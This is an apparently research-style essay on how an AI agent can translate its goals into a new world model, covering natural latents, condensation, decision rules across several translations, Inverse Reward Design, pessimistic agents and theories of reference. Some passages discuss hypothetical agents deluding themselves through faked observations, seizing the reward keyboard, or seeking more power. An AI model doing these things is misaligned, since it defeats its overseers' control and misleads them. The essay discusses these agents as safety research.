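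Now let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. They share about 0.53 bits of information, but no quantity that varies can be determined with certainty from each one alone. Suppose that f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂). X₁ = 0 can occur with X₂ = 0 or X₂ = 1, so f₂(0) and f₂(1) both equal f₁(0). X₁ = 1 can also occur with either value of X₂, so f₁(1) has the same value. Both functions are therefore constant.

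*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects this to two older ideas in information theory. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner measured what two variables have in common by the entropy of the largest quantity that one can calculate with certainty from either variable alone. This *common information* is 1 bit for the colour of the cards and 0 for the noisy copy. That quantity depends only on which combinations of values are possible, so even a slight chance of error can reduce the common information to zero. If a random bit replaces the copy 1% of the time, the two bits still have 0.955 bits of mutual information, but their common information is zero.

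Aaron Wyner asked in 1975 how much information a mediator must contain. For the copy with 10% errors, it must contain at least 0.873 bits. The smallest mediator is a hidden source bit, and X₁ and X₂ are independent copies of it, each wrong about 5.3% of the time. This pair has no exact natural latent, because one exists only if Gács and Körner's quantity, the shared information and Wyner's quantity are all equal, and here they are 0, 0.531 and 0.873 bits.

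The table shows how four possible latents fall short, in bits.

| Latent | Shared information left unexplained | Uncertainty after seeing X₁ | Uncertainty after seeing X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0.469 | 0 |
| The hidden source | 0 | 0.298 | 0.298 |

The last three are all mediators and make the same predictions, but none is a function of another. Suppose the goal is "keep the signal at 1", and its author thought of X₁ as the signal. An agent whose new model contains only the hidden source cannot translate this goal exactly. If it substitutes the source for X₁, their values will differ about one time in twenty.

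### How close to natural a latent can be

Most useful natural latents are therefore approximate. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates how good the approximation can be for two measurements that follow a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation ρ. It measures redundancy slightly differently, by how much the second measurement adds to what the first reveals about the latent. If the latent leaves a correlation of *r* between the measurements unexplained, the larger of the two redundancy errors is at least

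½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + *r*)) bits.

A latent that explains all the dependence between the measurements has *r* = 0. Its error approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1, and drops to zero only when the measurements are identical. Leaving some dependence unexplained reduces this error. With ρ = 0.8, leaving 0.05 of the 0.74 shared bits unexplained reduces it from 0.42 bits to 0.26. But for nearly identical measurements, no latent can bring both *r* and this error below about 0.21 bits.

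This limit may matter little for goals. Suppose each chunk of gas gives the temperature to within 0.001°C. Combining two such estimates halves the variance, which adds half a bit of information and narrows the margin to about 0.0007°C. An agent that wants the room at 20°C can ignore that half bit, because its goal doesn't depend on such small differences in temperature.

But like Armstrong's measure of mismatch, these errors are averages, so they can be small despite rare failures that the agent's actions could make common. In the coin example, an agent that could adjust the bias might keep it very close to ½, where the bias is almost useless for predicting the median.

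Researchers have had to repair parts of the approximate theory. The formulas above allow *stochastic* natural latents, which may contain randomness that the data do not determine, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem uses *deterministic* ones. The two researchers announced in 2025 that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one does too, but a step in the proof failed. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) recovered a related result by measuring errors differently. *Redux: stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (August 2026) gave a new proof that bounds the sum of the errors. Readers have asked for a smaller constant and a separate bound on each error.

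### Models that make different predictions

The translation theorem assumes that the two agents agree exactly about the probabilities of X₁ and X₂. This is a serious restriction, since an agent usually changes its model because the new one predicts better.

Two models can make similar predictions and still have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel with a million random input bits and a million output bits. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost sure that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Alice's natural latent is the full million bits and Bob's is a constant, and both are accurate to within about a billionth of a bit. Yet the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, so no bound that depends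 on this divergence in the usual way can limit how much their latents differ.

One commenter replied that Alice and Bob "legitimately live in very epistemically different worlds". That is fair, since a single use of the channel would almost certainly show which of them was right, and two people with mostly similar experience would rarely disagree so completely. But an agent's beliefs can change this much in an ontological crisis. Fifty bits of evidence could lead Alice to adopt Bob's beliefs, and a goal about the million-bit message would then have no counterpart in her new natural latent.

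Another commenter suggested that an agent undecided between two hypotheses would keep a separate set of concepts for each. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* suggests requiring that latents change little when the evidence changes. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) supports this idea with a theorem that if a latent stays approximately natural however one adjusts the probabilities of several hypotheses, it is approximately natural under each hypothesis alone. An agent still undecided between an old and a new theory could look for latents of this kind and expect them to stay approximately natural whichever theory it adopts, but in the channel example no such latent carries any of the message.

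Actions cause a further difficulty because they change the distribution. Suppose the agent puts a heater at one end of the tank. The two chunks now have different temperatures, and one cannot be inferred from the other, so the gas no longer has the single temperature that the goal refers to. The theorem does not determine whether "keep the gas at 20°C" now refers to the first chunk, the second or their average. A goal would be protected during such actions only if the latent remained natural under every plan the agent might adopt.

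The delusion box also remains a problem, because an exact natural latent is a function of the observations. Redundancy makes the deception harder, since the agent has to fake both parts of the data consistently, but doesn't prevent it.

### Which parts, and at what scale

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the data into X₁ and X₂, because different divisions give different natural latents. Neighbouring chunks of gas may share a local current as well as a temperature, while distant chunks share only the temperature. The same is true of divisions in time. The state of a kitchen now and its state a minute from now both reveal how hot the coffee is, but its state tomorrow reveals only the temperature of the room. A goal about hot coffee therefore depends on a latent that is natural over minutes but not over days.

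Adragna objects that any data set contains an enormous number of natural latents. All the dogs in a collection share whatever makes them dogs, but the grey, three-legged ones share something more. A collection of 100 dogs has about 10³⁰ subsets, and the theory does not determine which of them an AI system would learn about.

Some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others, so more agents will find them useful. This makes "dog" a safer concept to build a goal on than "grey dog with three legs". But the choice of scale still depends on the agent's interests, and a person may care about something very local, such as one particular dog.

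Observers also differ in what they can detect and calculate. Mediation only requires the chunks to be independent under each agent's own model. An agent that could follow the chaotic motion of the molecules might find connections between the chunks that temperature doesn't explain. It would then assign different probabilities to the observations than other agents do, so the theorem would not apply.

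People's values often fall outside the theorem for a simpler reason, which is that the available observations do not determine what people care about. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) connects the theory to the Pointers Problem, which is that people care about latent variables in their own models. In the discussion of the translation theorem, a commenter imagined sending out an AI system to gather data and then calculating what people care about from the system's latents, but added that typical sensors do not determine many of those things. The theorem applies to something like the happiness of distant strangers only if one can find observations that reveal it redundantly.

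### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory *Condensation* (2025), which Gillen and Chiang explain in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026), deals with concepts at several scales together. In this theory, a model may have a separate latent for every group of observations, and each latent contributes to exactly the observations in its group.

Suppose observations X₁ and X₂ each contain the bits *a* and *b* and a private random bit, and a third observation, X₃, contains *a* and a private random bit. No natural latent exists for all three. A latent containing only *a* would not explain why X₁ and X₂ also share *b*, and a latent that included *b* could not be determined from X₃. Condensation instead assigns *a* to all three observations, *b* to the pair X₁ and X₂, and each private bit to its own observation.

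A model's score on each group of observations is the sum of the information in each latent that contributes to any of them. This sum is never lower than the group's entropy. *Condensation* (Harwood, 2026) relates the score to compression, since entropy is close to the average length of the best possible code. In the example, X₃ has an entropy of 2 bits, and its latents, *a* and a private bit, also total 2 bits. If the model had assigned *b* to all three observations, the total for X₃ would be 3 bits, because reconstructing X₃ would require looking up a bit unrelated to it.

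A condensation is perfect if every group has the lowest possible score. Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations agree on bundles of latents, where a bundle consists of the latent for one group and the latents for all larger groups that contain it. Each bundle in one model determines the corresponding bundle in the other, and vice versa. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case, in which one latent contributes to all the observations and accounts for everything they share.

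In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) describes the theory's claim as roughly that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are. This is true of the bundles but may not be true of their parts. In the example, another model could assign the pair X₁ and X₂ a bit that records whether *a* and *b* differ, and all its scores would be just as good. The two models' bundles are equivalent because *a* and the new bit together determine *b*. An agent can therefore still translate the goal "keep *b* at 1", but "keep the pair's own latent at 1" would be a wrong translation.

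Perfect condensation is as fragile as an exact natural latent, because any one observation in a group must determine the group's latent. Gillen and Chiang give a more realistic example with 36 points in four similarly shaped clusters, which form two larger groups. A model with separate latents for the cluster positions, group positions and common shape scores fairly well, because one point gives a good idea of where its cluster is. A neural network that generates all 36 points from one random vector could fit the same distribution but would score badly, because reconstructing even one point would require the whole vector.

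Another of Eisenstat's theorems covers imperfect scores and bounds how much of a concept in one model is missing from a slightly larger bundle in the other. This helps because information that one agent stores under one concept may be partly stored under neighbouring concepts in another agent's model. Condensation therefore gives an agent more ways to translate a goal than a single natural latent does, but both agents must still start from the same observations and probabilities.

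### Do concepts converge in practice?

Wentworth and Lorell think that different minds usually arrive at similar concepts. They point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples. A word has far too many possible meanings to identify the right one from so few examples, so babies must have narrowed them down before hearing the word. Artificial neural networks also contain many representations that people can interpret. Engineers have successfully merged different networks, and a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggests that modern networks largely converge on common representations.

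This is good evidence that translation between people, and between people and current AI systems, is often possible, but it is weaker evidence that natural latents are the reason. Babies have similar brains and senses to the adults who teach them. Networks often learn from text and images that people made, and some of the networks that engineers merge are adapted versions of the same original. None of these cases involves models as different as classical and quantum physics.

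Convergence can also come from the training method. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof of this for a simple class of networks, deep linear networks with extra fixed layers. Two such networks will learn the same representation up to a rotation, even if they differ in size and train on different data. Most solutions that minimise the training error do not have this property, but stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, selects those that do. The proof also suggests at least six ways in which the agreement can break down. A designer who relied on this kind of convergence would need to know how the agent learned its new model as well as what the model predicts.

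## How to act when several translations remain

After trying all these methods, an agent may still have several maps left. It can keep them all and calculate the value of each available act under each map. To choose an act, it then needs a rule for combining values that differ between maps.

### A table of acts

In the earlier example with two hidden bits, the old goal was to keep a bit at 1. The agent now has four possible acts, none of which is certain to set both bits to 1. A sets the bits to 1 and 0, and B sets them to 0 and 1. C makes each bit 1 with probability 0.6, and D does so with probability 0.5. The table gives the expected utility of each act under each map.

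| Act | First bit | Second bit | Opposite of first bit | Opposite of second bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent could use any of these rules:

- *Weighted average*: give each map a weight and choose the act with the highest average utility.
- *Maximin*: choose the act whose lowest utility under any map is highest.
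- *Minimax regret*: an act's regret under a map is how far it falls short of the best available act under that map. Choose the act whose largest regret is smallest.
- *Unanimity*: prefer one act to another only if it is better under some map and worse under none.
- *Deference*: ask someone who may know which map is right.

Suppose first that only "first bit" and "second bit" remain. With equal weights, C has the highest average, 0.6. It also has the best worst case and the smallest maximum regret, 0.4. But if "first bit" has a weight of 0.7 and "second bit" 0.3, the averages are 0.7 for A and 0.6 for C, so the agent chooses A. Unanimity ranks C above D and leaves every other pair undecided.

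Adding the two opposite maps lowers the worst case for C to 0.4, so maximin switches from C to D, even though D is worse than C under both original maps. Minimax regret also chooses D. With equal weights, every act averages 0.5, so the agent is indifferent. Unanimity no longer ranks any act above another, because an act that is better under one map is worse under its opposite.

Removing maps can matter just as much. If the agent remembers that the old bit was 1 when the new bits were 1 and 0, the only maps left are "first bit" and "opposite of the second bit". A is then worth 1 under both, so the agent chooses it under every rule.

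### Ranges of weights

A weighted average requires exact weights, and an agent may have no good way to choose them, since weights based on description length depend on the programming language. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) let an agent use a set of probability distributions instead of one. They prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some such set. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian agents plan in much the same way.

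The agent can apply this rule by treating which map is right as an unknown fact. The rule becomes a weighted average if the set contains a single distribution, and maximin if it contains every possible distribution. Between these extremes, the choice can depend on the range of weights. If the weight of "first bit" could be anything from 0.5 to 0.8, A's lowest expected utility is 0.5 and the agent chooses C. If the range is 0.65 to 0.8, that minimum rises to 0.65 and the agent chooses A.

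One of the conditions is *uncertainty aversion*, which means that an agent who is indifferent between two acts finds a mixture of them at least as good as either. Under maximin, for example, A and B each have a worst case of 0, but a coin toss between them has an expected utility of 0.5 under every map.

This makes the agent's preferences depend on what else it might do. Maximin with the first two maps ranks D above A. But it ranks an even chance of A or B, with a worst case of 0.5, above an even chance of D or B, with a worst case of 0.25. B offsets A's failure under "second bit", while D has no such failure to offset. Classical expected utility theory forbids this reversal. Gilboa and Schmeidler forbid it only when both acts are mixed with the same constant act, which gives the same outcome whatever the facts are.

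*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines unanimity and maximin. It defines choosing one act over another as objectively rational if the first act's expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in a set, and as subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high. With the first two maps and every possible weighting, choosing C over D is rational in both senses, while choosing C over A is only subjectively rational. An agent could use unanimity wherever it ranks the options and maximin elsewhere. The two rules never conflict, because an act that is at least as good under every distribution also has at least as good a worst case.

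### Comparing utilities across maps

Gilboa and Schmeidler assume one utility function and many probability distributions. An agent with several translations has several utility functions, so it also has to decide how a gain under one compares with a gain under another. Rescaling or shifting a utility function can make a great difference to an agent that combines several, though it makes none to an agent that uses only that function. The table shows what happens with the first two maps when "second bit" is rescaled and "first bit" keeps its utilities of 0 and 1.

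| Utilities under "second bit" | Equal weights | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | C | C | C |
| 0 and 10 | B | C | B |
| 1 and 2 | C | A | C |

Averaging and minimax regret depend on the relative size of the utility functions' units, and maximin also depends on each function's zero point. Only unanimity gives the same result in every row.

The same difficulty arises when someone is unsure which moral theory is true. They have to compare how bad a broken promise is according to one theory with how bad a headache is according to another, although nothing in either theory relates its scale to the other's. Jennifer Carr proposed avoiding such comparisons by spreading belief over smaller normative hypotheses instead of whole theories. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* replies that the difficulty also arises for smaller hypotheses, so comparisons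 of value still need to be justified, although it argues that Carr's method can still be put into practice. An agent would face the same problem if it replaced its maps with many separate beliefs about how much better one state is than another.

Translations have an advantage over moral theories because they all come from the same U. A utility of 1 means "the old bit is at 1" under every map, which is a good reason to prefer the first row of the table. Translations may also agree about familiar cases. For example, rest mass and relativistic mass are nearly equal at everyday speeds, so the agent can count a kilogram equally under both.

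But a shared U does not settle every comparison. Suppose one surviving map is "first bit" and the other is a blurred version of "second bit", which mixes it with its opposite in the ratio 3 to 1. The blurred map still preserves predictions, and gives a utility of 0.75 if the second bit is 1 and 0.25 if it is 0. With equal weights, A now averages 0.625 and C 0.575, so the agent chooses A. If it first stretches the blurred utilities to run from 0 to 1, it chooses C again. The agent should keep the narrower range if the blur reflects doubt about which value of the second bit is the good one, but stretch it if the blur is a side effect of forcing a match between two models.

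*Moral Uncertainty* (2020) has a chapter on *variance voting*, a method of rescaling that gives every theory's values the same variance. This would undo the blur here. However, the variance depends on which options are included, so adding an option that nobody would choose can change the decision.

A shared scale can also let one translation dominate. Suppose an agent that wants mass gives rest mass a weight of 99% and relativistic mass 1%. It can have a 1.5 kg ball at rest or a ball with a rest mass of 1 kg moving very fast. The fast ball has the higher weighted average once its relativistic mass exceeds 51 kg, which happens at about 0.9998*c*. Since relativistic mass has no upper limit, the agent may end up devoting all its effort to a translation that it considers 99% likely to be wrong. *Moral Uncertainty* discusses the equivalent problem for moral theories as "fanaticism". Maximin avoids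 the problem here because the fast ball is worth only 1 kg in the worst case.

### Rewards that agreed until the lava appeared

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) tested worst-case planning on a closely related problem. A designer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot that has to cross a grid to reach a target, and she prefers that it take dirt paths rather than grass. The grid she has in mind contains no lava, so reward functions that punish, ignore or reward lava would all produce the same behaviour there, just as several maps can agree about everything in an old model.

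The robot therefore treats the written reward function only as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes she is more likely to write a function when the resulting behaviour better serves her true goal on her own grid. From this, it infers a probability distribution over true reward functions, in which the weight on lava remains highly uncertain. It then draws a sample of these functions and plans for the worst case among them.

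In new grids where 5% of the cells were lava, this robot mostly avoided the lava, while a robot that took the written function literally was more likely to drive through it. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers describing each cell. It did worse when Alice's reward function relied on a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that matched behaviour planned from those labels, and also work out how uncertain to be about that sum.

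Averaging would not have made the robot cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average over many reward functions is the same as maximising a single average function. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, its average is 0, and the robot takes any shortcut across it. Planning for the worst case keeps the robot off the lava, but would also keep it away from a pot of gold if it had never seen gold before.

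The choice of zero made a large difference in their preliminary tests. If the designer shifts every candidate function so that one action is worth 0 under all of them, a worst-case planner will choose that action unless another is better under every candidate. The same reasoning explains the last row of the rescaling table, where adding 1 to "second bit" makes A worth 1 under both maps. If A is what the agent is already doing, the agent carries on unless some change is better under every map. If the agent instead measures gains relative to D, it chooses C.

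Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points: the robot's starting state, its average behaviour on the original grid, and a measure of how much reward was available overall. Average behaviour worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the old and new grids. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation. An agent in an ontological crisis may not have a comparable reference point, because its new model may contain nothing that resembles its old behaviour.

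They could also find the worst function either once for the whole route or separately at each step. Finding it at each step worked better, probably because no single function in a limited sample penalized every dangerous kind of cell. But for surviving translations, this can be too pessimistic. An agent that performs A and then B has the right bit at 1 for one of the two steps, whichever of the first two maps is correct. A step-by-step worst case gives this plan no credit, as if the correct map could change between steps.

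An agent can also subtract a penalty for disagreement between the candidates from an act's average utility. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares planning for the worst of 100 sampled reward functions with subtracting 100 times the variance of their values. A penalty this large can conflict with unanimity. Suppose one act gives utilities of 1 and 0.5 under the two maps, and another gives 0 under both. The first act's average is 0.75 and its variance is 0.0625, so its score is 0.75 − 6.25 = −5.5. The second act scores 0, so the agent chooses it even though it is worse under both maps.

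### How pessimistic to be

Maximin requires a limit on which maps to admit, because for any given act, someone can usually invent a map under which it is terrible. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, set the limit with a number β between 0 and 1. Their agent assigns a probability to each of many world models, which predict rewards as well as observations. It admits models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy whose worst case across the admitted models is best.

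Applied to the maps, with weights of 0.4 for "first bit", 0.3 for "second bit", 0.2 for "opposite of the first bit" and 0.1 for "opposite of the second bit", the rule gives these choices:

| β | Maps admitted | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | First bit | A |
| 0.65 | First bit and second bit | C |
| 0.95 | All four | D |

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any event of a certain class, even if its designers never thought of the event. A model can match the true world until some event happens for the first time, then predict zero reward forever. No evidence can count against this model before the event happens. If the agent considers this model, any plan that would immediately cause the event has a worst case of zero reward. The agent then picks a plan with a better worst case or, if there is none, lets a human mentor choose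 the action.

The probability that the agent ever breaks such a precedent on its own is at most (1 − β)/*w*, where *w* is the prior probability of the model that predicts zero reward. If *w* is one in a million, this bound is 1% or lower only when β is at least 0.99999999. The agent must also be able to represent the model, so the result covers only events that are not too hard to detect computationally. The idealised agent needs far too much computation to run except with very simple classes of models.

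Pessimism could also protect against the delusion box. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent with two models of its reward, one in which the reward is whatever number someone enters on a keyboard and another in which it is how satisfied the operators really are. Taking over the keyboard would earn high reward under the first model and low reward under the second, so a pessimistic agent that considers both has no reason to do it. They present this argument as informal, and it works only if β is high enough for the agent to consider the second model.

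They prove that, despite its pessimism, their agent does at least as well as its mentor in the long run, while asking the mentor less and less often. But the proof relies on the agent seeing its rewards, which gradually brings the admitted models into agreement about the policy it follows. Translations that preserve predictions equally well will never agree in this way, so an agent that cannot observe its true utility may have to stay just as pessimistic forever. The argument about precedents is easier to apply to translations, provided the agent admits one under which the new event is a disaster. For example, if it admits "second bit", it has a reason not to use the magnet that holds the second bit at 0.

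### Staying undecided

An agent that follows unanimity will often have no preference between two acts, which is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose A+ is like A but also gives the second bit a 0.1 chance of being 1. With the first two maps, A+ is better than A, but the agent has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B. If it were indifferent between A and B, it would prefer A+ to B.

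In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that systems making high-stakes decisions should either have preferences with gaps of this kind or assign probabilities to which of two outcomes is better. When its preferences don't settle a choice, such a system could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, treat the options as equally good, look for a clearly better option, or do research to break the tie. Eckersley considers none of these ideal.

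An agent that chooses freely between options the maps rank differently can end up worse off after several steps. If it starts with A+, it could swap it for B and then B for A. It has no objection to either swap, but A is worse than A+ under both maps. It can prevent this by remembering what it gave up and refusing to end with something that every map ranks below that.

Eckersley also suggests taking the act that is most likely to be best, provided it beats the runner-up by some margin of probability, and asking for supervision otherwise. This avoids comparing scales, because it uses only each map's ranking. With a weight of 0.7 on the map that ranks A first and 0.3 on the map that ranks B first, the agent chooses A if the required margin is less than 0.4. With equal weights, it asks for supervision. It never chooses C, because neither map ranks it first, even though C may be the most sensible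 compromise.

Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. The two-bit example gives some reason to doubt this, because uncertainty about a goal restrains an agent only where the possible goals conflict. A larger power supply that let the agent set both bits to 1 would be better under both "first bit" and "second bit", so the agent would want it even without knowing which map is right.

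### When to ask

Asking which map is right is more useful the more the answer could change what the agent does. With equal weights on the first two maps, the agent can get an expected utility of 0.6 without asking, by choosing C. If it asks someone who certainly knows which map is right, it can then choose whichever of A or B gives a utility of 1. It should ask if asking lowers its utility by less than 0.4. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, choosing A already gives an expected utility of 0.7, so an answer can add at most 0.3.

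The person may also be wrong. If she gives the right answer with probability *q*, whichever map is correct, following her advice has an expected utility of *q*. The agent should follow it only if *q* exceeds 0.6, the expected utility of the best compromise, C, and otherwise choose C. Her advice can therefore be more reliable than the agent's own guess, which has a 0.5 chance of being correct, and still not be worth following.

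The agent can lose this reason to ask if it averages too early. Suppose it replaces both maps with a fixed utility of ½ for each bit that is 1. No answer can then change the value of A. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* makes the related point that replacing an unseen reward with its expected value preserves expected utility but changes regret, which is the shortfall compared with an agent that knew the truth from the start. After the replacement, the agent used for comparison no longer knows the true reward either, so regret leaves out part of the loss caused by ignorance.

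People cannot answer questions constantly, so the agent needs to know when to ask. Cohen and Hutter's agent randomly picks a world model and a model of its mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for when a concept breaks down in a new model, and argues that this is an excellent time to be cautious or ask for feedback. This only works if the agent notices the change. AIXI, for example, would move from classical to quantum physics by shifting probability from some programs to others, as it does after every observation, and its algorithm would not treat this shift as special.

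It can be safer for the agent to let the person act than to ask her to approve a plan, because, as Cohen and Hutter warn, a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions. But letting her act works only for things she can do. If she has never heard of the second bit, her behaviour does not show whether she wants it at 1.

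### When nobody has an answer

A person who wrote the goal in the old model may know things that the agent does not, such as what the old bit was when she wrote the goal or why she cared about it. But once she learns the new model, she may be left with the same set of maps as the agent. Armstrong separates the case in which people have a preference but haven't expressed it in enough detail from the case in which the preference itself is underdefined. Asking more questions helps in the first case, but in the second the agent needs another way to resolve the ambiguity. His Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist, for example, might have had no answer in the 1980s if asked which loyalty came first.

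People may also give answers that cannot all be right. Suppose the author says that outcome X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X. Eckersley shows that similar cycles arise from principles that many people accept about the welfare of populations. Every consistent ranking contradicts at least one of the three answers. If the agent spreads its belief over consistent rankings, the probabilities that each answer is wrong therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one answer is wrong with probability 1/3 or more. For a cycle of *k* answers, this minimum is 1/*k*. If the agent instead leaves comparisons undecided, it must leave at least two undecided, because any two of the answers imply the opposite of the third.

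The agent can sometimes wait. If it can undo A later but not B, it may prefer A for now, so that it can still switch if the author makes up her mind. Waiting has a downside if the bits matter in the meantime, and it doesn't help if she never decides. Delegating the choice doesn't always help either. Kosoy's agent with an outside adviser has no protection against irreversible mistakes that neither of them can recognise.

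If the author has no view and answers by tossing a coin, the value of asking her depends on how the agent treats her answer. An agent that treats it as a report of what the goal already meant should give it a reliability of 0.5, ignore it and choose C. An agent that treats it as deciding what the goal means from now on should follow it and choose A or B. The rules for combining maps do not determine which agent is right. The second agent must also word the question carefully, because an author without a settled view may choose whichever bit the agent mentions first.

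## Whether the choice of map is discovered or decided

When an author says which bit she meant, she can be reporting a fact only if one map was already correct before she spoke. Predictions cannot have made that map correct, because all the remaining maps preserve them. Some philosophers think other facts can make one map correct, such as the history of her words, the structure of the world or her past choices. Others think that when the maps agree on predictions, no further fact makes one of them correct.

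### The history of a word

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what a word refers to depends on how people came to use it as well as on what they believe. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes is a different compound, XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart, and a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts about "water". Putnam holds that the man on Earth nevertheless referred to H₂O and his double to XYZ, because each used the word for whatever was the same liquid as the samples around him.

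Kuhn's two students could mean different things by "mass" because they had learned different laws first. If Putnam is right, encountering different samples is enough to make two people mean different things by the same word, and an agent can often find out which samples an author encountered. In the ring of four identical rooms, for example, an author who wrote "this room" meant the one she was standing in.

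An author may also refer to something she cannot recognise. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms, because other speakers could tell the two apart. So if an author cannot choose between two maps, an expert on the subject may still be able to say which one fits her words.

History does not help with the two hidden bits, because neither bit ever affected anything the author observed. It also leaves some choices open when the author had plenty of contact with the thing in question. A student who learned the word "mass" from a brass weight was handling an object with both a rest mass and a relativistic mass. Putnam leaves it to science to find out whether two samples are the same liquid, but physics cannot determine whether "the same mass", as the student used it, meant the same rest mass or the same relativistic mass.

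What a term refers to can also differ from what the utility function's author wanted. Suppose an agent from Earth has to keep a town's reservoir full of water, and the town moves to Twin Earth. If "water" means H₂O, the agent should leave the reservoir empty, although XYZ would serve the townspeople just as well. So even a correct theory of reference wouldn't determine what the agent should value.

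### Natural properties

A later argument of Putnam's threatens any attempt to fix reference by adding more theory. As Lewis (1983) restates it in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, any consistent theory is true of any large enough world under countless interpretations of its words. Given one such interpretation, we can produce others by swapping the objects in the world for one another and reinterpreting every word to match. "The diamond is in the vault" stays true if "diamond" now refers to a spoon, "vault" refers to a lake, and "in" holds between two things exactly when the object the first replaced is inside the object the second replaced. Adding that "diamond" refers to whatever caused people to use the word doesn't help, because "caused" can be reinterpreted in the same way.

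This allows far more freedom than an automorphism does, because the shuffle also redefines the dynamics and observations.

Lewis thinks our words obviously have fairly definite meanings, so something other than our own stipulations must help fix them. He proposes that some properties are more natural than others, and that the more natural ones are better candidates for words to refer to. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, illustrate the idea with being negatively charged, which on Lewis's view is much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon.

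Naturalness would also help with the problem that a theory's simplicity depends on the language used to state it. Lewis points out that any theory can be stated as one short axiom, "everything is F", if F is a predicate that applies to all things in exactly those possible worlds where the theory is true. He blocks this by requiring basic terms to refer to perfectly natural properties. A designer who accepted this would have a reason, other than convenience, to measure description length in one language rather than another.

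Lewis's view rules out translations such as "the first bit until noon and the second bit afterwards". It may also favour rest mass over relativistic mass, although Field argued that there is no fact about which of them Newton's "mass" referred to. But the first and second bits seem equally natural, so the view gives the agent no reason to choose between them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Properties*, some sceptics hold that differences in naturalness are only projections of human concerns onto the world. If they are right, an agent that prefers natural properties is still following someone's interests. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (2015) argues that Lewis's use of naturalness has implausible commitments, and considers alternatives. People also care about some very unnatural things, such as national borders, so a strong preference for natural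 properties could mistranslate their goals.

### Past choices as evidence

An agent's behaviour can contain information that its old model and utility function lack. Suppose the agent in de Blanc's corridor wanted to stand at the old third location, and always walked to the left end and then took two steps right to get there. In the real corridor, which has five locations, this took it to location 3. Walking to the right end and taking one step left would have taken it to location 4. The old model treats the two routines as equivalent, but they suggest different translations.

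Armstrong has proposed that an agent infer its earlier values from its behaviour, much as it might infer another person's. One reply is that this moves the mapping problem into the model of behaviour. An agent that always stopped at location 3 may have wanted to be there, or it may have wanted location 4 and always stopped one step short because it thought the corridor had only four locations. To compare these explanations, the agent needs an account of its mistakes. That account has to describe the old model and how its states relate to the goal in the new one, which is what the agent was trying to find out.

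Behaviour alone isn't enough, as the reply says and as Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations of the chocolate buyer also suggest. But the routine is still evidence, because the second explanation has to add a systematic error that the first doesn't need, and a plausible model of errors could make one explanation much more probable than the other. The proposal also rests on a modest hope, that the result will extend the old preferences at least a little instead of restating them in the old terms.

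This kind of evidence exists only where the old model was wrong about what the agent's actions did. It cannot distinguish "first bit" from "opposite of the second bit" in the earlier example, where both maps gave every old plan the same expected utility.

### When nothing makes a translation correct

Quine's best-known example is a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate it as "rabbit" or as "undetached part of a rabbit". With suitable changes to the translations of words like "same" and "one", either choice fits everything the speakers would say. Quine thought that nothing makes either translation the correct one, rather than that the correct one is hidden.

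This position still leaves room for discovery, because what speakers would say includes their answers in situations that have never come up. Suppose the author of the two-bit goal would reliably choose the first bit once she learned about the magnet. Someone who follows Quine can accept this as a fact about her that the agent could discover. The tie remains only if her answer would depend on how the agent phrased the question.

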